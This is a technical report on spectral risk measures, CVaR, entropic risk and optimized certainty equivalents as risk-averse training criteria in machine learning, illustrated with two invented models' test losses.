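# Spectral risk measures and optimized certainty equivalents in learning theory

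## The loss distribution and why one might not average it

Spectral risk measures and optimized certainty equivalents are two families of formulas that turn a probability distribution of losses into a single number. They come from mathematical finance and the economics of decisions under uncertainty. Learning algorithms ordinarily minimise the average loss, but machine learning researchers replace it with one of these formulas when they want bad outcomes to count for more than they do in an average. A spectral risk measure weights losses by rank, giving larger losses at least as much weight as smaller ones. An optimized certainty equivalent (OCE) is a chosen reference level plus a penalty for losses that deviate from it. Both families include the plain average and the mean of the worst few per cent of losses.

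### A model's losses as a distribution

To evaluate a trained model h, we run it on a test example Z, drawn at random from the kind of data the model will meet. A loss function ℓ assigns the result a number ℓ(h; Z), which is larger the worse the model did. The loss might be the squared error of a forecast, or the negative log-probability that the model gave to the right answer. Since Z is random, the loss is a random variable, which we write as L.

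The distribution function F(t) = P(L ≤ t) gives the probability that the loss L is at most t. Given n test losses, the natural estimate of F(t) is the fraction of them at or below t, known as the empirical distribution function. The quantile function q maps a probability u to the smallest t for which F(t) ≥ u, so q(0.5) is the median and q(0.9) is the level that nine losses in ten do not exceed.

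Take two invented models, tested on ten examples each:

- Model A: 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6
- Model B: 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3

For simplicity, we treat each list as the whole distribution, with probability 1/10 on each entry. A is usually better than B but occasionally much worse. Its median is 1 and its 0.9-quantile is 4, compared with 2 and 3 for B.

The expected loss E[L] is 2.0 for A and 2.2 for B. In practice nobody knows the true distribution, so the standard method, empirical risk minimisation, chooses the candidate model h with the smallest average training loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(h; Zᵢ). If A and B were the candidates and these ten losses were the training losses, it would choose A.

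The name of that recipe follows classical learning theory, where "the risk" means the expected loss, as Holland and Tanabe (2021) explain in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, a survey of the alternatives. In the wider sense used from here on, a risk functional is any rule that assigns a number to a loss distribution, and the expected loss is one of many such rules.

Averaging makes sense when losses add up over many uses. Over a thousand uses, A should have a total loss of about 2,000 and B about 2,200, so the system's owner should prefer A. Averaging becomes a problem when losses do not add up in this way. Holland and Tanabe list cases in which a model with the best average can still be bad: classes so rare that errors on them barely change the mean, groups with few members in the data, test data that differ from the training data, and rare catastrophes.

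*Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of the group problem that leads to one of the alternatives to averaging. A minority makes up a fraction α of the population, the relation between features and labels is different for that minority, and nobody recorded who belongs to it. One sensible strategy is to guard against the worst case over all subsets of that size. For α = 0.2 and ten examples, the subsets are pairs. The worst pair under model A has losses 4 and 6, an average of 5, while no pair under model B averages more than 3. Anyone who fears that the minority's losses are in the tail should therefore prefer B, even without knowing who belongs to the minority.

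### Value-at-risk, CVaR and entropic risk

The simplest tail measure is a quantile. Value-at-risk at tail fraction α is VaR_α = q(1 − α), the smallest level that the loss exceeds with probability at most α. Banks have long used it to set capital. Its well-known weakness is that it depends only on where the tail begins, not on how large the losses in it are. A and B both have VaR_0.2 = 3, and A's would still be 3 if its loss of 6 were 600.

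Conditional value-at-risk repairs this by averaging over the tail:

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

CVaR_α is the mean of the worst fraction α of losses. CVaR_1 is the ordinary mean, and CVaR_0.2 is 5 for A and 3 for B, the two figures from the minority example. It is also called expected shortfall, average value-at-risk or superquantile.

Many texts describe CVaR as the expected loss given that the loss exceeds value-at-risk. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, derive that description from the general definition when the distribution is continuous. It can fail for a list of test losses, whose distribution is discrete. None of B's losses exceeds its VaR_0.2 of 3, so there is nothing to average. Replacing "exceeds" with "is at least" gives the correct value for B but not for A, because three of A's losses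 are at least 3 and their mean is 4.33, not its CVaR of 5. This modified average can also fall when a model gets worse. Raising one of A's losses from 2 to 3 lowers it from 4.33 to 4.

The integral avoids the problem by taking only as much of the probability at the quantile as it needs to fill the tail. Writing v for VaR_α, it equals

CVaR_α = (1/α) { E[L; L > v] + v · (α − P(L > v)) },

where E[L; L > v] is the expectation with losses of v or less set to zero. For B at α = 0.2 the first term vanishes and the second gives 3, so two of the three tied losses enter the tail. For A at α = 0.25 the tail holds the 6, the 4 and half of the 3, for a value of 4.6. The detail matters beyond bookkeeping. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compared the competing definitions and found that most agree for continuous losses but can come apart when the distribution has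 jumps, and that a careless version may then lose the mathematical properties that recommend CVaR in the first place. Jumps are the normal case in data analysis, since every finite sample has them; *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* works out the theory with that case in view.

Entropic risk takes a different route. It passes every loss through an exponential, averages, and then undoes the exponential:

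(1/γ) log E[exp(γL)], with γ > 0.

Transforming outcomes before averaging them is an old idea. Daniel Bernoulli used a logarithm in the eighteenth century to explain why nobody would pay a fortune to play a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected payout. In the entropic risk, the exponential inflates large losses. At γ = 1 the entropic risk is about 3.92 for A and 2.37 for B, and A's single loss of 6 supplies 80 per cent of the sum inside the logarithm. The parameter γ sets the aversion to high losses. As Föllmer and Weber note, the value rises with γ, from the mean when γ is near zero to the largest possible loss as γ grows without limit. The ranking can change as γ rises. At γ = 0.1 the values are about 2.17 for A and 2.22 for B, so A still has the lower risk.

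In this report, L is always a loss, so larger is worse, and α is the fraction of losses in the tail. The original papers also use two other conventions. Finance papers describe a position by its gain X = −L, so inequalities flip and adding cash lowers the risk. Many authors also index CVaR by the quantile level where the tail begins. Holland and Tanabe do this with β = 1 − α, so CVaR_0.05 in this report is their CVaR at level 0.95.

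### Properties that separate the functionals

Mathematicians compare risk functionals by the properties they satisfy. The table lists the seven most commonly used. In it, ρ is a risk functional, L and L′ are losses on the same test examples, c is a constant, and w is a weight between 0 and 1.

| Property | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Law invariance: only the distribution of losses matters | ρ(L) = ρ(L′) if L and L′ have the same F | Shuffling A's losses among the ten examples leaves its mean at 2.0 |
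| Monotonicity: higher losses never give a lower value | if L ≤ L′ on every example, ρ(L) ≤ ρ(L′) | Raising A's 6 to 8 lifts CVaR_0.2 from 5 to 6 |
| Shift by constants: a sure extra loss adds exactly itself | ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c | Adding 1 to each of B's losses moves its entropic risk from 2.37 to 3.37 |
| Positive homogeneity: the value scales with the losses | ρ(cL) = cρ(L) for c ≥ 0 | Doubling A's losses takes CVaR_0.2 from 5 to 10 |
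| Convexity: a blend is no worse than the blended values | ρ(wL + (1 − w)L′) ≤ wρ(L) + (1 − w)ρ(L′) | Averaging A's and B's losses example by example gives a CVaR_0.2 of at most 4 |
| Subadditivity: a sum is no worse than the summed values | ρ(L + L′) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(L′) | Adding A's and B's losses gives a CVaR_0.2 of at most 8 |
| Comonotonic additivity: no discount when losses rise together | ρ(L + L′) = ρ(L) + ρ(L′) if L and L′ are comonotone | If A and B rank the examples alike, the sum has a CVaR_0.2 of exactly 8 |

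Two losses are comonotone when no pair of examples exists between which one loss rises and the other falls. If lists A and B above give the losses on the same examples in the same order, the two largest sums are 6 + 3 and 4 + 3, with mean 8. Under any other alignment, one model may have high loss on examples where the other has low loss, and the tail of the sum can get lighter but not heavier.

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed that a sensible measure of financial risk should satisfy four of these properties. They called a risk measure coherent if it is monotone, shifts with constants, is positively homogeneous and is subadditive. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, defined a convex risk measure by keeping the first two properties and replacing the other two with convexity. Every coherent measure is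 convex, because applying subadditivity to λL and (1 − λ)L′, for λ between 0 and 1, and then using homogeneity gives the convexity inequality. Conversely, a convex measure that is also positively homogeneous is subadditive, because ρ(L + L′) = 2ρ(½L + ½L′) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(L′). A coherent measure need not be law invariant or comonotonically additive.

In finance, convexity expresses the principle that diversification should not increase risk. In learning, it applies to averaging models. Suppose the loss is a convex function of the prediction, as squared error is. If we average the predictions of two models, the loss on each example is at most the average of their two losses. Monotonicity then bounds the averaged model's risk ρ by the risk of the averaged losses, and convexity bounds that by the average of the two models' risks. The argument needs both properties, and some familiar criteria have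 only one. Mean plus variance, for example, is convex but not monotone. It assigns 2 + 4 = 6 to a model whose loss is 0 or 4 with equal probability, but only 4 to a model that always loses 4, even though the second model is never better and is worse half the time.

Value-at-risk is monotone, homogeneous and comonotonically additive, but it is neither subadditive nor convex. Suppose one component of a system loses 1 on the first of ten examples and nothing elsewhere, and a second component loses 1 on the second example only. At α = 0.1 each component has a value-at-risk of 0, because its probability of loss is no more than a tenth. Their sum loses 1 on two of the ten examples, so its value-at-risk is 1. CVaR_0.1 is 1 for each component and 1 for the sum. CVaR has all seven properties, and Föllmer and Weber add that CVaR_α is the smallest law-invariant convex risk measure that never falls below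 VaR_α.

Entropic risk is convex but not coherent. Doubling A's losses raises its entropic risk at γ = 1 from 3.92 to 9.72, well over twice as much, so positive homogeneity fails. The same figures are a counterexample to subadditivity and comonotonic additivity when L and L′ both equal A's loss. Entropic risk is, however, additive for independent losses. Whether the lack of homogeneity is a defect depends on the use. Föllmer and Schied dropped the requirement deliberately because the risk of a financial position may grow faster than its size, since a very large holding is hard to sell. In machine learning, the practical consequence is that γ has units. Switching from nats to bits multiplies every log-loss by about 1.44, so someone who leaves γ unchanged inadvertently makes the criterion more averse to high losses.

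For a single list of test losses, law invariance is a mild restriction, but it rules out criteria that depend on which example produced which loss. One such criterion is the worst average loss over recorded demographic groups, which can change if the same losses fall on different people.

For monotone, law-invariant functionals, the choice of functional can reverse the ranking of two models only if their quantile functions cross. If U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, q(U) has the same distribution as L. When one model's quantile function is nowhere above another's, its q(U) is never the larger of the two, so every such functional gives it a risk no higher than the other's. This is always true when a classifier scores 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, because the quantile function of the model with the lower error rate is nowhere above the other's. The quantile functions of models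 A and B do cross. A's is below B's up to u = 0.5, equal to it from there to 0.8, and above it over the last fifth.

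## Building a spectral risk measure from weights on ranked losses

Because the quantile functions of A and B cross, any comparison between the two models depends on how much each part of the range counts. A spectral risk measure sets this directly. It multiplies each quantile by a weight and adds up the results:

ρ_s(L) = ∫ s(u) q(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The weight function s is called the spectrum, and its argument u runs from 0 for the mildest losses to 1 for the worst. The constant spectrum s(u) = 1 gives the mean. A spectrum that rises with u puts more weight on the worst losses, where A does badly.

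### Acerbi's conditions on the spectrum

Not every weight function produces a sensible functional. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, worked out which ones make ρ_s coherent; the journal version appeared as *Spectral measures of risk* (2002). He wrote about profits, so his weights fall with rank where those for losses rise. For losses, his theorem is that ρ_s is coherent if and only if

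1. s is non-negative,
2. s is non-decreasing,
3. s integrates to one.

Law invariance, positive homogeneity and comonotonic additivity hold without these conditions. They follow from the behaviour of quantiles, which double when the losses double and add up when two losses are comonotone. Each condition secures one of the remaining three properties.

The integral of s must be one so that adding a constant c to every loss raises ρ_s by exactly c. Adding c to every loss adds c to every quantile, which raises ρ_s by c times the integral of s.

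Negative weights break monotonicity, so a model can have a lower risk than another despite doing no better on any example. With two equally likely examples, the weights could be −0.5 on the smaller loss and 1.5 on the larger. These weights rise with rank and sum to one, but a model with losses of 0 and 4 has a risk of 6, while a model with losses of 2 and 4 has a risk of 5.

If the weights decrease as losses get larger, the weighted sum of ranked losses is not subadditive. For example, with weight 0.7 on the smaller of two losses and 0.3 on the larger, a model with losses 0 and 2 scores 0.6, and so does a model with losses 2 and 0. Adding the two models' losses gives 2 on both examples, which scores 2, more than the 1.2 total of their separate scores. Averaging the losses gives 1 on both examples, which scores 1 rather than 0.6, so this functional would penalise diversification.

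A single drop in the weights is enough to cause the problem. Acerbi's proof uses two losses that rank the examples the same way except for one swapped pair, at the two ranks where the weight drops. With four equally likely examples and weights 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, let the first loss be 0, 1, 3, 4 and the second 0, 2, 1, 3. Their risks are 2.2 and 1.7, which total 3.9, but the risk of their sum, 0, 3, 4, 7, is 4.1. The excess of 0.2 is the drop in weight, 0.2, times the gap of 1 between the swapped values in the second loss.

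Value-at-risk has a spectrum that is an infinitely narrow spike at u = 1 − α, with no weight on the worse losses beyond it. Acerbi calls this about the furthest one can get from an admissible shape. Rank weights that rise and fall still define a distortion risk measure, but not a coherent one.

Among spectra that meet the three conditions, Acerbi saw no financial reason to prefer one to another, and he treated the choice as reflecting the investor's own aversion to risk. He also acknowledged that, as his colleague Dirk Tasche had pointed out, the insurance mathematician Wang proved a very similar theorem in the mid-1990s, before Artzner and colleagues published their axioms.

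### From a spectrum to weights on a sample

For n test losses the integral becomes a short calculation. Sort the losses from smallest to largest and write L₍ᵢ₎ for the i-th. The quantile function is a staircase that equals L₍ᵢ₎ for u between (i − 1)/n and i/n, so the weight on that loss is the integral of s over the same interval:

ρ_s = Σ wᵢ L₍ᵢ₎, where wᵢ = ∫ s(u) du over the i-th of n equal bins.

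*Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures* (Mehta, Roulet and colleagues, 2022) uses this weighted sum as a training objective and writes it as a sort of the losses followed by a dot product with the weights. Acerbi's theorem also holds for any fixed n, so the sum is coherent exactly when the weights wᵢ are non-negative, never decrease with rank and sum to one.

For s(u) = 2u and ten losses, the i-th weight is (i² − (i − 1)²)/100 = (2i − 1)/100, so the weights increase from 0.01 to 0.19 in steps of 0.02.

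- Model A: 0.21 from the three losses of 1, 0.48 from the two losses of 2, then 0.45, 0.68 and 1.14 from the 3, the 4 and the 6. The total is 2.96.
- Model B: 0.01 from the loss of 1, 0.96 from the six losses of 2 and 1.53 from the three losses of 3. The total is 2.50.

A has the lower mean loss, 2.0 compared with 2.2, but B has the lower risk under this spectrum. The ranking changes even though the spectrum gives some weight to every loss and less than a fifth of the total weight to the largest of the ten.

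The result is the expected larger of two independently drawn losses. To draw a loss at random, pick U uniformly between 0 and 1 and take q(U). The larger of two such draws is q(max(U₁, U₂)), because q never decreases. Both uniform numbers are at most u with probability u², so their maximum has density 2u, and the expected larger loss is ∫ 2u q(u) du. With ten examples, the i-th ranked loss is the maximum in 2i − 1 of the 100 ordered pairs drawn with replacement, which agrees with its weight of (2i − 1)/100. Someone who uses A twice should therefore expect the worse loss to average 2.96.

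Some authors sample the spectrum at one point in each bin instead of integrating over it. Acerbi's version, translated to losses, uses s((i − 1)/n) and rescales the weights to sum to one, which gives 3.07 for A and 2.53 for B. Holland and Tanabe use the other end of the bin, s(i/n), which gives 2.87 and 2.47 after rescaling. Acerbi proved that his version converges to the true value with probability one as n grows, provided that s is bounded and the mean loss is finite. The choice therefore hardly matters for large samples, but it does matter for small samples and spectra with jumps. At α = 0.25, integrating over the bins gives A's correct CVaR of 4.6, while Acerbi's rule gives 5 and Holland and Tanabe's gives 4.33. Integration is safer because it gives exactly the plug-in estimate.

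### Common spectra

The table lists the spectra that Mehta and colleagues treat as standard, with values for the running example.

| Functional | Spectrum s(u) | What the parameter does | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | None | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| CVaR_α | 1/α for u > 1 − α, otherwise 0 | Smaller α narrows the tail; α = 1 is the mean | 5.00 (α = 0.2) | 3.00 |
| Extremile | r·u^(r−1), with r ≥ 1 | Number of draws whose expected maximum it is; r = 1 is the mean | 2.96 (r = 2), 4.29 (r = 5) | 2.50, 2.83 |
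| Exponential | k·e^(ku)/(e^k − 1), with k > 0 | Weight on the worst rank is e^k times that on the best; k near 0 approaches the mean | 2.98 (k = 2) | 2.49 |

CVaR has the only spectrum in the table that jumps. It gives zero weight to losses below the tail and equal weight to losses inside it. Acerbi gives the example of an investor whom no CVaR would satisfy because the investor also wants to distinguish between portfolios that differ only in their milder outcomes. Such an investor needs a spectrum that is positive everywhere.

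The extremile generalises the two-draw calculation to r draws. The probability that r uniform numbers are all at most u is u^r, which has density r·u^(r−1). The parameter r need not be a whole number, and a small increase can matter, since the ranking of A and B reverses at about r = 1.26. Daouia and colleagues introduced extremiles in 2019 using a level τ between 0 and 1 instead of r. *Multivariate M-extremiles* (Merlo, Bignozzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the conversion r = log(1/2)/log τ for τ ≥ 1/2. This makes τ^r = 1/2, so for a continuous distribution the τ-quantile is the median of the maximum of r draws, and the extremile is the mean of that maximum. At τ = 0.9, r is about 6.6. When τ is below 1/2, the weights favour small losses and the measure is not coherent.

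Ranking requires a single number per example, which limits the whole approach. To handle outcomes with several components, Merlo and colleagues choose a direction, rank the examples by their projection onto it, and apply the extremile weights to that ranking.

The exponential spectrum comes from finance, where, as Mehta and colleagues note, it has been used to model risk aversion when setting the margins that futures clearinghouses require. Despite its name, it behaves quite differently from entropic risk because it exponentiates the rank of a loss rather than its size. At k = 2, the worst of ten losses has a weight of 0.21 whether it is 6 or 600. Unlike γ, the parameter k has no units, so rescaling the losses doesn't change the degree of risk aversion.

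### Every spectral risk is a mixture of CVaRs

CVaR has a special place in the family because the others are averages of it. To see this, take a probability distribution m over tail fractions α and average the corresponding CVaRs. The rank u lies in the tail of CVaR_α only if α is at least 1 − u, and there it has weight 1/α. The average therefore has the spectrum

s(u) = ∫ (1/α) m(dα), with α running from 1 − u to 1.

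As u rises, more of the tails include it, so s never falls. Conversely, we can recover m from any non-decreasing s. The probability on α = 1, which is the mean, is s(0). Wherever s rises at a rank u, the probability on the tail fraction α = 1 − u is the amount of the rise times 1 − u. If s is smooth, m has density α·s′(1 − α) for α < 1. Integration by parts shows that the total probability is one whenever s integrates to one.

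For s(u) = 2u, s(0) = 0 and the slope is 2 everywhere, so the mixture has density 2α. Wide tails get more weight than narrow ones, and the average tail fraction is 2/3. For an extremile with r > 1 draws, the density is r(r − 1)α(1 − α)^(r−2) and the average tail fraction is 2/(r + 1), which is 1/3 at r = 5.

The same decomposition works rank by rank on a sample. The ten weights for s(u) = 2u start at 0.01 and rise in steps of 0.02, which is equivalent to putting a weight of 0.1 on the mean of all ten losses and 0.02k on the mean of the worst k, for each k from 1 to 9. For A, the mean of all ten losses contributes 0.20 and the other nine terms contribute 2.76 together, for a total of 2.96 again.

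Acerbi built his class by averaging CVaRs, and this construction proves the half of his theorem that the counterexamples leave open. Each CVaR is coherent, and an average of coherent measures is coherent, so any spectrum that meets the three conditions gives a coherent measure. Averaging CVaRs is also a convenient way to design a spectrum. Someone who cares equally about average performance and the worst fifth can average the mean loss and the CVaR of the worst fifth, which gives a weight of 0.5 up to u = 0.8 and 3 above it. The resulting risk is 3.5 for A and 2.6 for B.

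Different mixtures give different functionals. Kusuoka (2001), in *On Law Invariant Coherent Risk Measures*, proved this for bounded losses, and Pichler and Shapiro (2012), in *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations*, set out the one-to-one map between spectra and mixtures. The map excludes mixtures that put probability on α = 0, the largest possible loss, because no ordinary weight function can reproduce them.

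### Kusuoka's theorem

Some law-invariant coherent measures are not spectral. One example is the maximum of two spectral risks, CVaR_0.5 and a mixture of 60 per cent mean and 40 per cent CVaR_0.1. These risks are 3.4 and 3.6 for A, and 2.6 and 2.52 for B, so the maximum is 3.6 for A and 2.6 for B. If A and B rank the examples alike, the maximum for the sum of their losses is 6.12, which is less than 3.6 + 2.6 = 6.2. Comonotonic additivity therefore fails, so no single spectrum can produce this measure.

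Kusuoka proved that nothing more exotic exists. A functional ρ on bounded losses is coherent and law invariant, with a continuity condition given below, if and only if there is a set M of probability distributions over tail fractions such that

ρ(L) = sup over m in M of ∫ CVaR_α(L) m(dα).

Each integral is a spectral risk except in the special case α = 0, and Kusuoka showed that the supremum can be taken over spectral risks alone. Every law-invariant coherent measure is therefore the supremum of some collection of spectral risks. If the measure is also comonotonically additive, a single mixture is enough.

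His proof starts from a theorem of Delbaen's, which expresses a coherent measure as the largest expected loss over a set of reweighted distributions. Under law invariance, the weights can be rearranged among the outcomes. The total is highest when the largest weights are paired with the largest losses, and that highest total is a spectral risk.

The theorem has three technical conditions, and later authors have relaxed or clarified each of them.

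The continuity condition, known as the Fatou property, requires ρ(L) to be at most the limit inferior of ρ(Lₙ) whenever uniformly bounded losses Lₙ converge in probability to L. Jouini, Schachermayer and Touzi showed in *Law Invariant Risk Measures have the Fatou Property* that law invariance already implies this condition, so it need not be assumed separately. They also state the version for convex measures, which subtracts a penalty v(m) from each integral before taking the supremum and covers entropic risk.

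Assuming that losses are bounded is awkward in learning, since squared errors and log-losses can be arbitrarily large. Pichler and Shapiro work with losses that have a finite p-th moment for some p ≥ 1, a class that includes every loss with a finite mean.

Finally, the probability space must have no atoms, meaning no single outcomes with positive probability. Every point in a test sample is an atom, but Pichler and Shapiro showed that the theorem still holds for n equally likely points. It can fail when the probabilities are unequal. Suppose there are two outcomes, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and let ρ(L) be the loss on the first. Two different losses can never have the same distribution on this space, so ρ is law invariant, and it is also coherent. A loss of 0 on the first outcome and 3 on the second has mean 2, but ρ assigns it 0. A spectral risk is never below the mean, so ρ cannot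 be a supremum of spectral risks. When test examples have unequal weights, there can therefore be law-invariant coherent criteria that Kusuoka's theorem does not cover.

### Pichler's minimisation over functions

A supremum is inconvenient inside an optimisation. To minimise it over models, an algorithm has to solve a maximisation problem for every candidate, and an error in the inner problem can spoil the outer one. Sorting solves the inner problem for a single spectral risk, but the weight on each example then depends on the losses of all the others. Pichler (2018), in *Spectral Risk Measures, With Adaptions For Stochastic Optimization*, replaced the supremum with a minimum. For bounded losses,

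ρ_s(L) = inf over f of { E[f(L)] + ∫ f*(s(u)) du },

where f ranges over convex functions and f*(y) is the largest value of xy − f(x) over all x, known as the convex conjugate of f.

By the definition of f*, f(x) + f*(y) is at least xy. Setting x = q(u) and y = s(u) and integrating over u shows that every f gives an upper bound on ρ_s(L). Pichler then gives an f for which this bound equals ρ_s(L). Its slope at x is s(F(x)), the weight that the spectrum gives to a loss of size x, and its conjugate term is zero.

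For s(u) = 2u and model A, this function is f(x) = 1.04 + 2E[max(x − L, 0)], where 1.04 is the expected minimum of two draws. It turns losses of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 into 1.04, 1.44, 2.44, 3.84, 5.44 and 9.04. The plain average of A's ten transformed losses is 2.96, which equals A's spectral risk. With the same function, the average for B is 2.76, an upper bound on B's spectral risk of 2.50. The bound is loose because the best f depends on the loss distribution.

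The gain for optimisation is that the model and f can be chosen together in a single minimisation. With f held fixed, the objective is an ordinary average in which each example contributes separately, without any sorting. The price is a search over functions. For CVaR that search shrinks to a single number λ:

CVaR_α = min over λ of { λ + (1/α) E[max(L − λ, 0)] }.

Other spectra need more unknowns. Pichler suggests replacing s with a staircase, which makes the risk a weighted sum of finitely many CVaRs, each with its own λ. If the staircase lies on or above s and the losses are non-negative, the result is an upper bound on the true optimum. On a training set of n examples, a staircase with n steps, each at the average height of s over its bin, reproduces the sample risk exactly and needs at most n − 1 values of λ, though the equal mix of mean and CVaR_0.2 needs only one.

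## Building an optimized certainty equivalent from a penalty on deviations

The CVaR formula minimises over a single number λ and penalises losses above λ at the rate 1/α. An optimized certainty equivalent has the same structure but allows other penalties. These depend on how far a loss lies from λ, whereas the weights in a spectral risk measure depend on the loss's rank. Optimized certainty equivalents grew out of the older certainty equivalent of expected utility theory.

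### The ordinary certainty equivalent

Suppose a decision maker's dislike of a loss x is v(x), where v is strictly increasing. The ordinary certainty equivalent of a random loss L is the sure loss that this person dislikes exactly as much:

C(L) = v⁻¹(E[v(L)]).

If v(x) = x² and losses are non-negative, C is the root mean square of the losses, which is 2.68 for A and 2.28 for B.

Adding a constant to every loss generally does not raise C by that constant. Adding 1 to each of A's losses, for example, raises C by only 0.81, from 2.68 to 3.49. Adding the same constant to both models' losses can even reverse their ranking. If every loss rises by c, the mean square becomes 7.2 + 4c + c² for A and 5.2 + 4.4c + c² for B, so A has the lower C once c exceeds 5.

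Such constants arise in practice. Suppose A and B predict a length, and their losses are negative log-densities. Switching from metres to millimetres adds log 1000, about 6.9, to every loss. This changes the preferred model from B to A, although neither model's predictions have changed.

Exponential disutility avoids the problem. With v(x) = exp(γx), adding c to the loss multiplies E[v(L)] by exp(γc), and the logarithm in v⁻¹ turns that factor back into an added c. The resulting certainty equivalent is entropic risk. A linear v also works and gives the mean. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* (2017) notes that these are also the only two cases in which the certainty equivalent rewards diversification. *Entropy coherent and entropy convex measures of risk* begins with a wider class of functionals based on expected disutility and finds that requiring them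 to shift with constants leads back to the entropic family. Anyone who wants the shift property with a different attitude to large losses therefore needs another construction.

### Paying part of the loss in advance

Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle proposed one in 1986, in work on optimisation under uncertainty. The decision maker pays an amount λ now, at face value. The rest of the loss, L − λ, comes later and costs φ(L − λ), where φ is a disutility function. The optimized certainty equivalent is the lowest expected total cost:

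ρ_φ(L) = min over λ of { λ + E[φ(L − λ)] }.

The shift property now holds for any φ. If every loss rises by c, the decision maker can pay c more in advance and face the same remainder, so the minimum rises by exactly c.

The optimized certainty equivalent was originally defined for uncertain income. *Some Studies on Stochastic Optimization based Quantitative Risk Management* (2025) describes it as the present value of the best split between consumption now and consumption later. For an income X and a utility function u, it is the maximum over η of η + E[u(X − η)], and the risk is its negative. Substituting L = −X, λ = −η and φ(t) = −u(−t) into that negative gives the formula for losses.

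The 1986 proposal preceded the axioms for coherent and convex risk measures by more than a decade. Ben-Tal and Teboulle returned to it in *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures* (2007), which showed that it produces a wide family of convex risk measures and connected it to divergences between probability distributions.

A standard OCE places four conditions on φ:

1. φ is convex and closed. Closedness matters only at the edge of a region where φ is infinite.
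2. φ(0) = 0.
3. φ has slope 1 at 0, or has a kink there whose range of slopes includes 1.
4. φ is non-decreasing.

The OCE is convex because φ is convex. If λ and λ′ are the best advance payments for L and L′, the decision maker can pay wλ + (1 − w)λ′ towards wL + (1 − w)L′. By the convexity of φ, the resulting cost is at most the same weighted average of the two original costs.

Conditions 1 to 3 imply that φ(t) ≥ t for every t, because a convex function never falls below a line that touches it. Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026), in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, interpret this as charging at least face value for whatever the advance payment leaves uncovered. A sure loss of c therefore has a risk of exactly c, because paying c in advance brings the total cost to c and no other payment makes it lower.

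The construction fails if φ does not have a slope of 1 anywhere. For φ(t) = 2t, the objective is 2E[L] − λ, which decreases without limit as λ grows. The problem is less serious if the slope is 1 at some point other than 0. *Stochastic Root Finding for Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Hamm, Salfeld and Weber, 2013) works through an example equivalent to φ(t) = exp(2t) − 1, whose slope at 0 is 2. A standard normal loss then has a risk of 0.847, compared with an entropic risk of 1 at γ = 2. The gap of 0.153 is the same for every loss distribution, so losses are still ranked in the same order, but a sure loss of 0 has a risk of −0.153.

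The last condition, that φ is non-decreasing, makes the OCE monotone. If L never exceeds L′, the objective for L is no higher than the objective for L′ at every λ, so its minimum is no higher either. Blier-Wong and colleagues use "OCE" for the wider class that doesn't require this condition and reserve "standard OCE" for the monotone members. They derive the whole class from axioms.

φ may be infinite in places. If it is 0 for t ≤ 0 and infinite for t > 0, the advance payment must cover every possible outcome, and the OCE is the largest possible loss.

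### Expected loss plus a penalty for spread

Lee, Park and Shin (2020), in *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, rewrite the OCE in a form that is easier to interpret. Let the excess disutility be ψ(t) = φ(t) − t, the part of the charge above face value. Substituting t + ψ(t) for φ(t) cancels the two λ's outside ψ and leaves

ρ_φ(L) = E[L] + min over λ of E[ψ(L − λ)].

The OCE is thus the mean loss plus the smallest expected penalty for deviating from an anchor λ. Since φ(t) ≥ t, the penalty ψ is never negative, so the OCE is never below the mean. If ψ is positive everywhere except at 0, the OCE equals the mean only for a constant loss.

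A penalty for spread has to apply on both sides of the anchor. Suppose φ(t) is 5t above 0 and t below it. The excess φ(t) − t is zero below the anchor, so placing λ at or above the largest loss avoids the penalty altogether. The OCE is then just the mean, even though φ weights losses above the anchor five times as heavily. The slope of φ must fall below 1 on the negative side so that setting λ too high is also penalized.

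The table gives common choices of φ, with values for the running example.

| Functional | φ(t) | Best anchor | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | t | Any number | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| CVaR_α, α = 0.2 | max(t, 0)/α | VaR_α, sometimes with larger values | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| Half mean, half CVaR_0.2 | 3t above 0, 0.5t below | As for CVaR_0.2 | 3.50 | 2.60 |
| Entropic risk, γ = 1 | (exp(γt) − 1)/γ | The entropic risk itself | 3.92 | 2.37 |
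| Mean-variance, c = 1 | t + ct² | The mean | 5.20 | 2.56 |
| Truncated quadratic, c = 1 | t + ct² for t ≥ −1/(2c), otherwise −1/(4c) | 3.17 for A, 2.28 for B | 4.22 | 2.51 |

The mean takes one line to derive. With φ(t) = t the objective is λ + E[L] − λ = E[L], whatever the anchor.

A steeply rising φ puts more emphasis on large losses. Blier-Wong and colleagues proved that if φ(t) > t for every t other than 0, no other φ gives the same OCE. Two different penalties of this kind therefore give different risks for at least some loss distributions.

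### CVaR and the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

For φ(t) = max(t, 0)/α, the objective is

G(λ) = λ + (1/α) E[max(L − λ, 0)].

Raising λ by a small amount costs that amount now and saves it, multiplied by 1/α, whenever the loss is above λ. The slope of G to the right of λ is therefore 1 − P(L > λ)/α. G falls as long as more than a fraction α of losses lie above λ, and it stops falling at the smallest λ for which P(L > λ) ≤ α. That is VaR_α. Writing v for this value and substituting it gives

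G(v) = v + (1/α) { E[L; L > v] − v · P(L > v) } = (1/α) { E[L; L > v] + v · (α − P(L > v)) }.

The right-hand side is the general formula for CVaR, so the minimum of G is CVaR_α for discrete and continuous losses alike.

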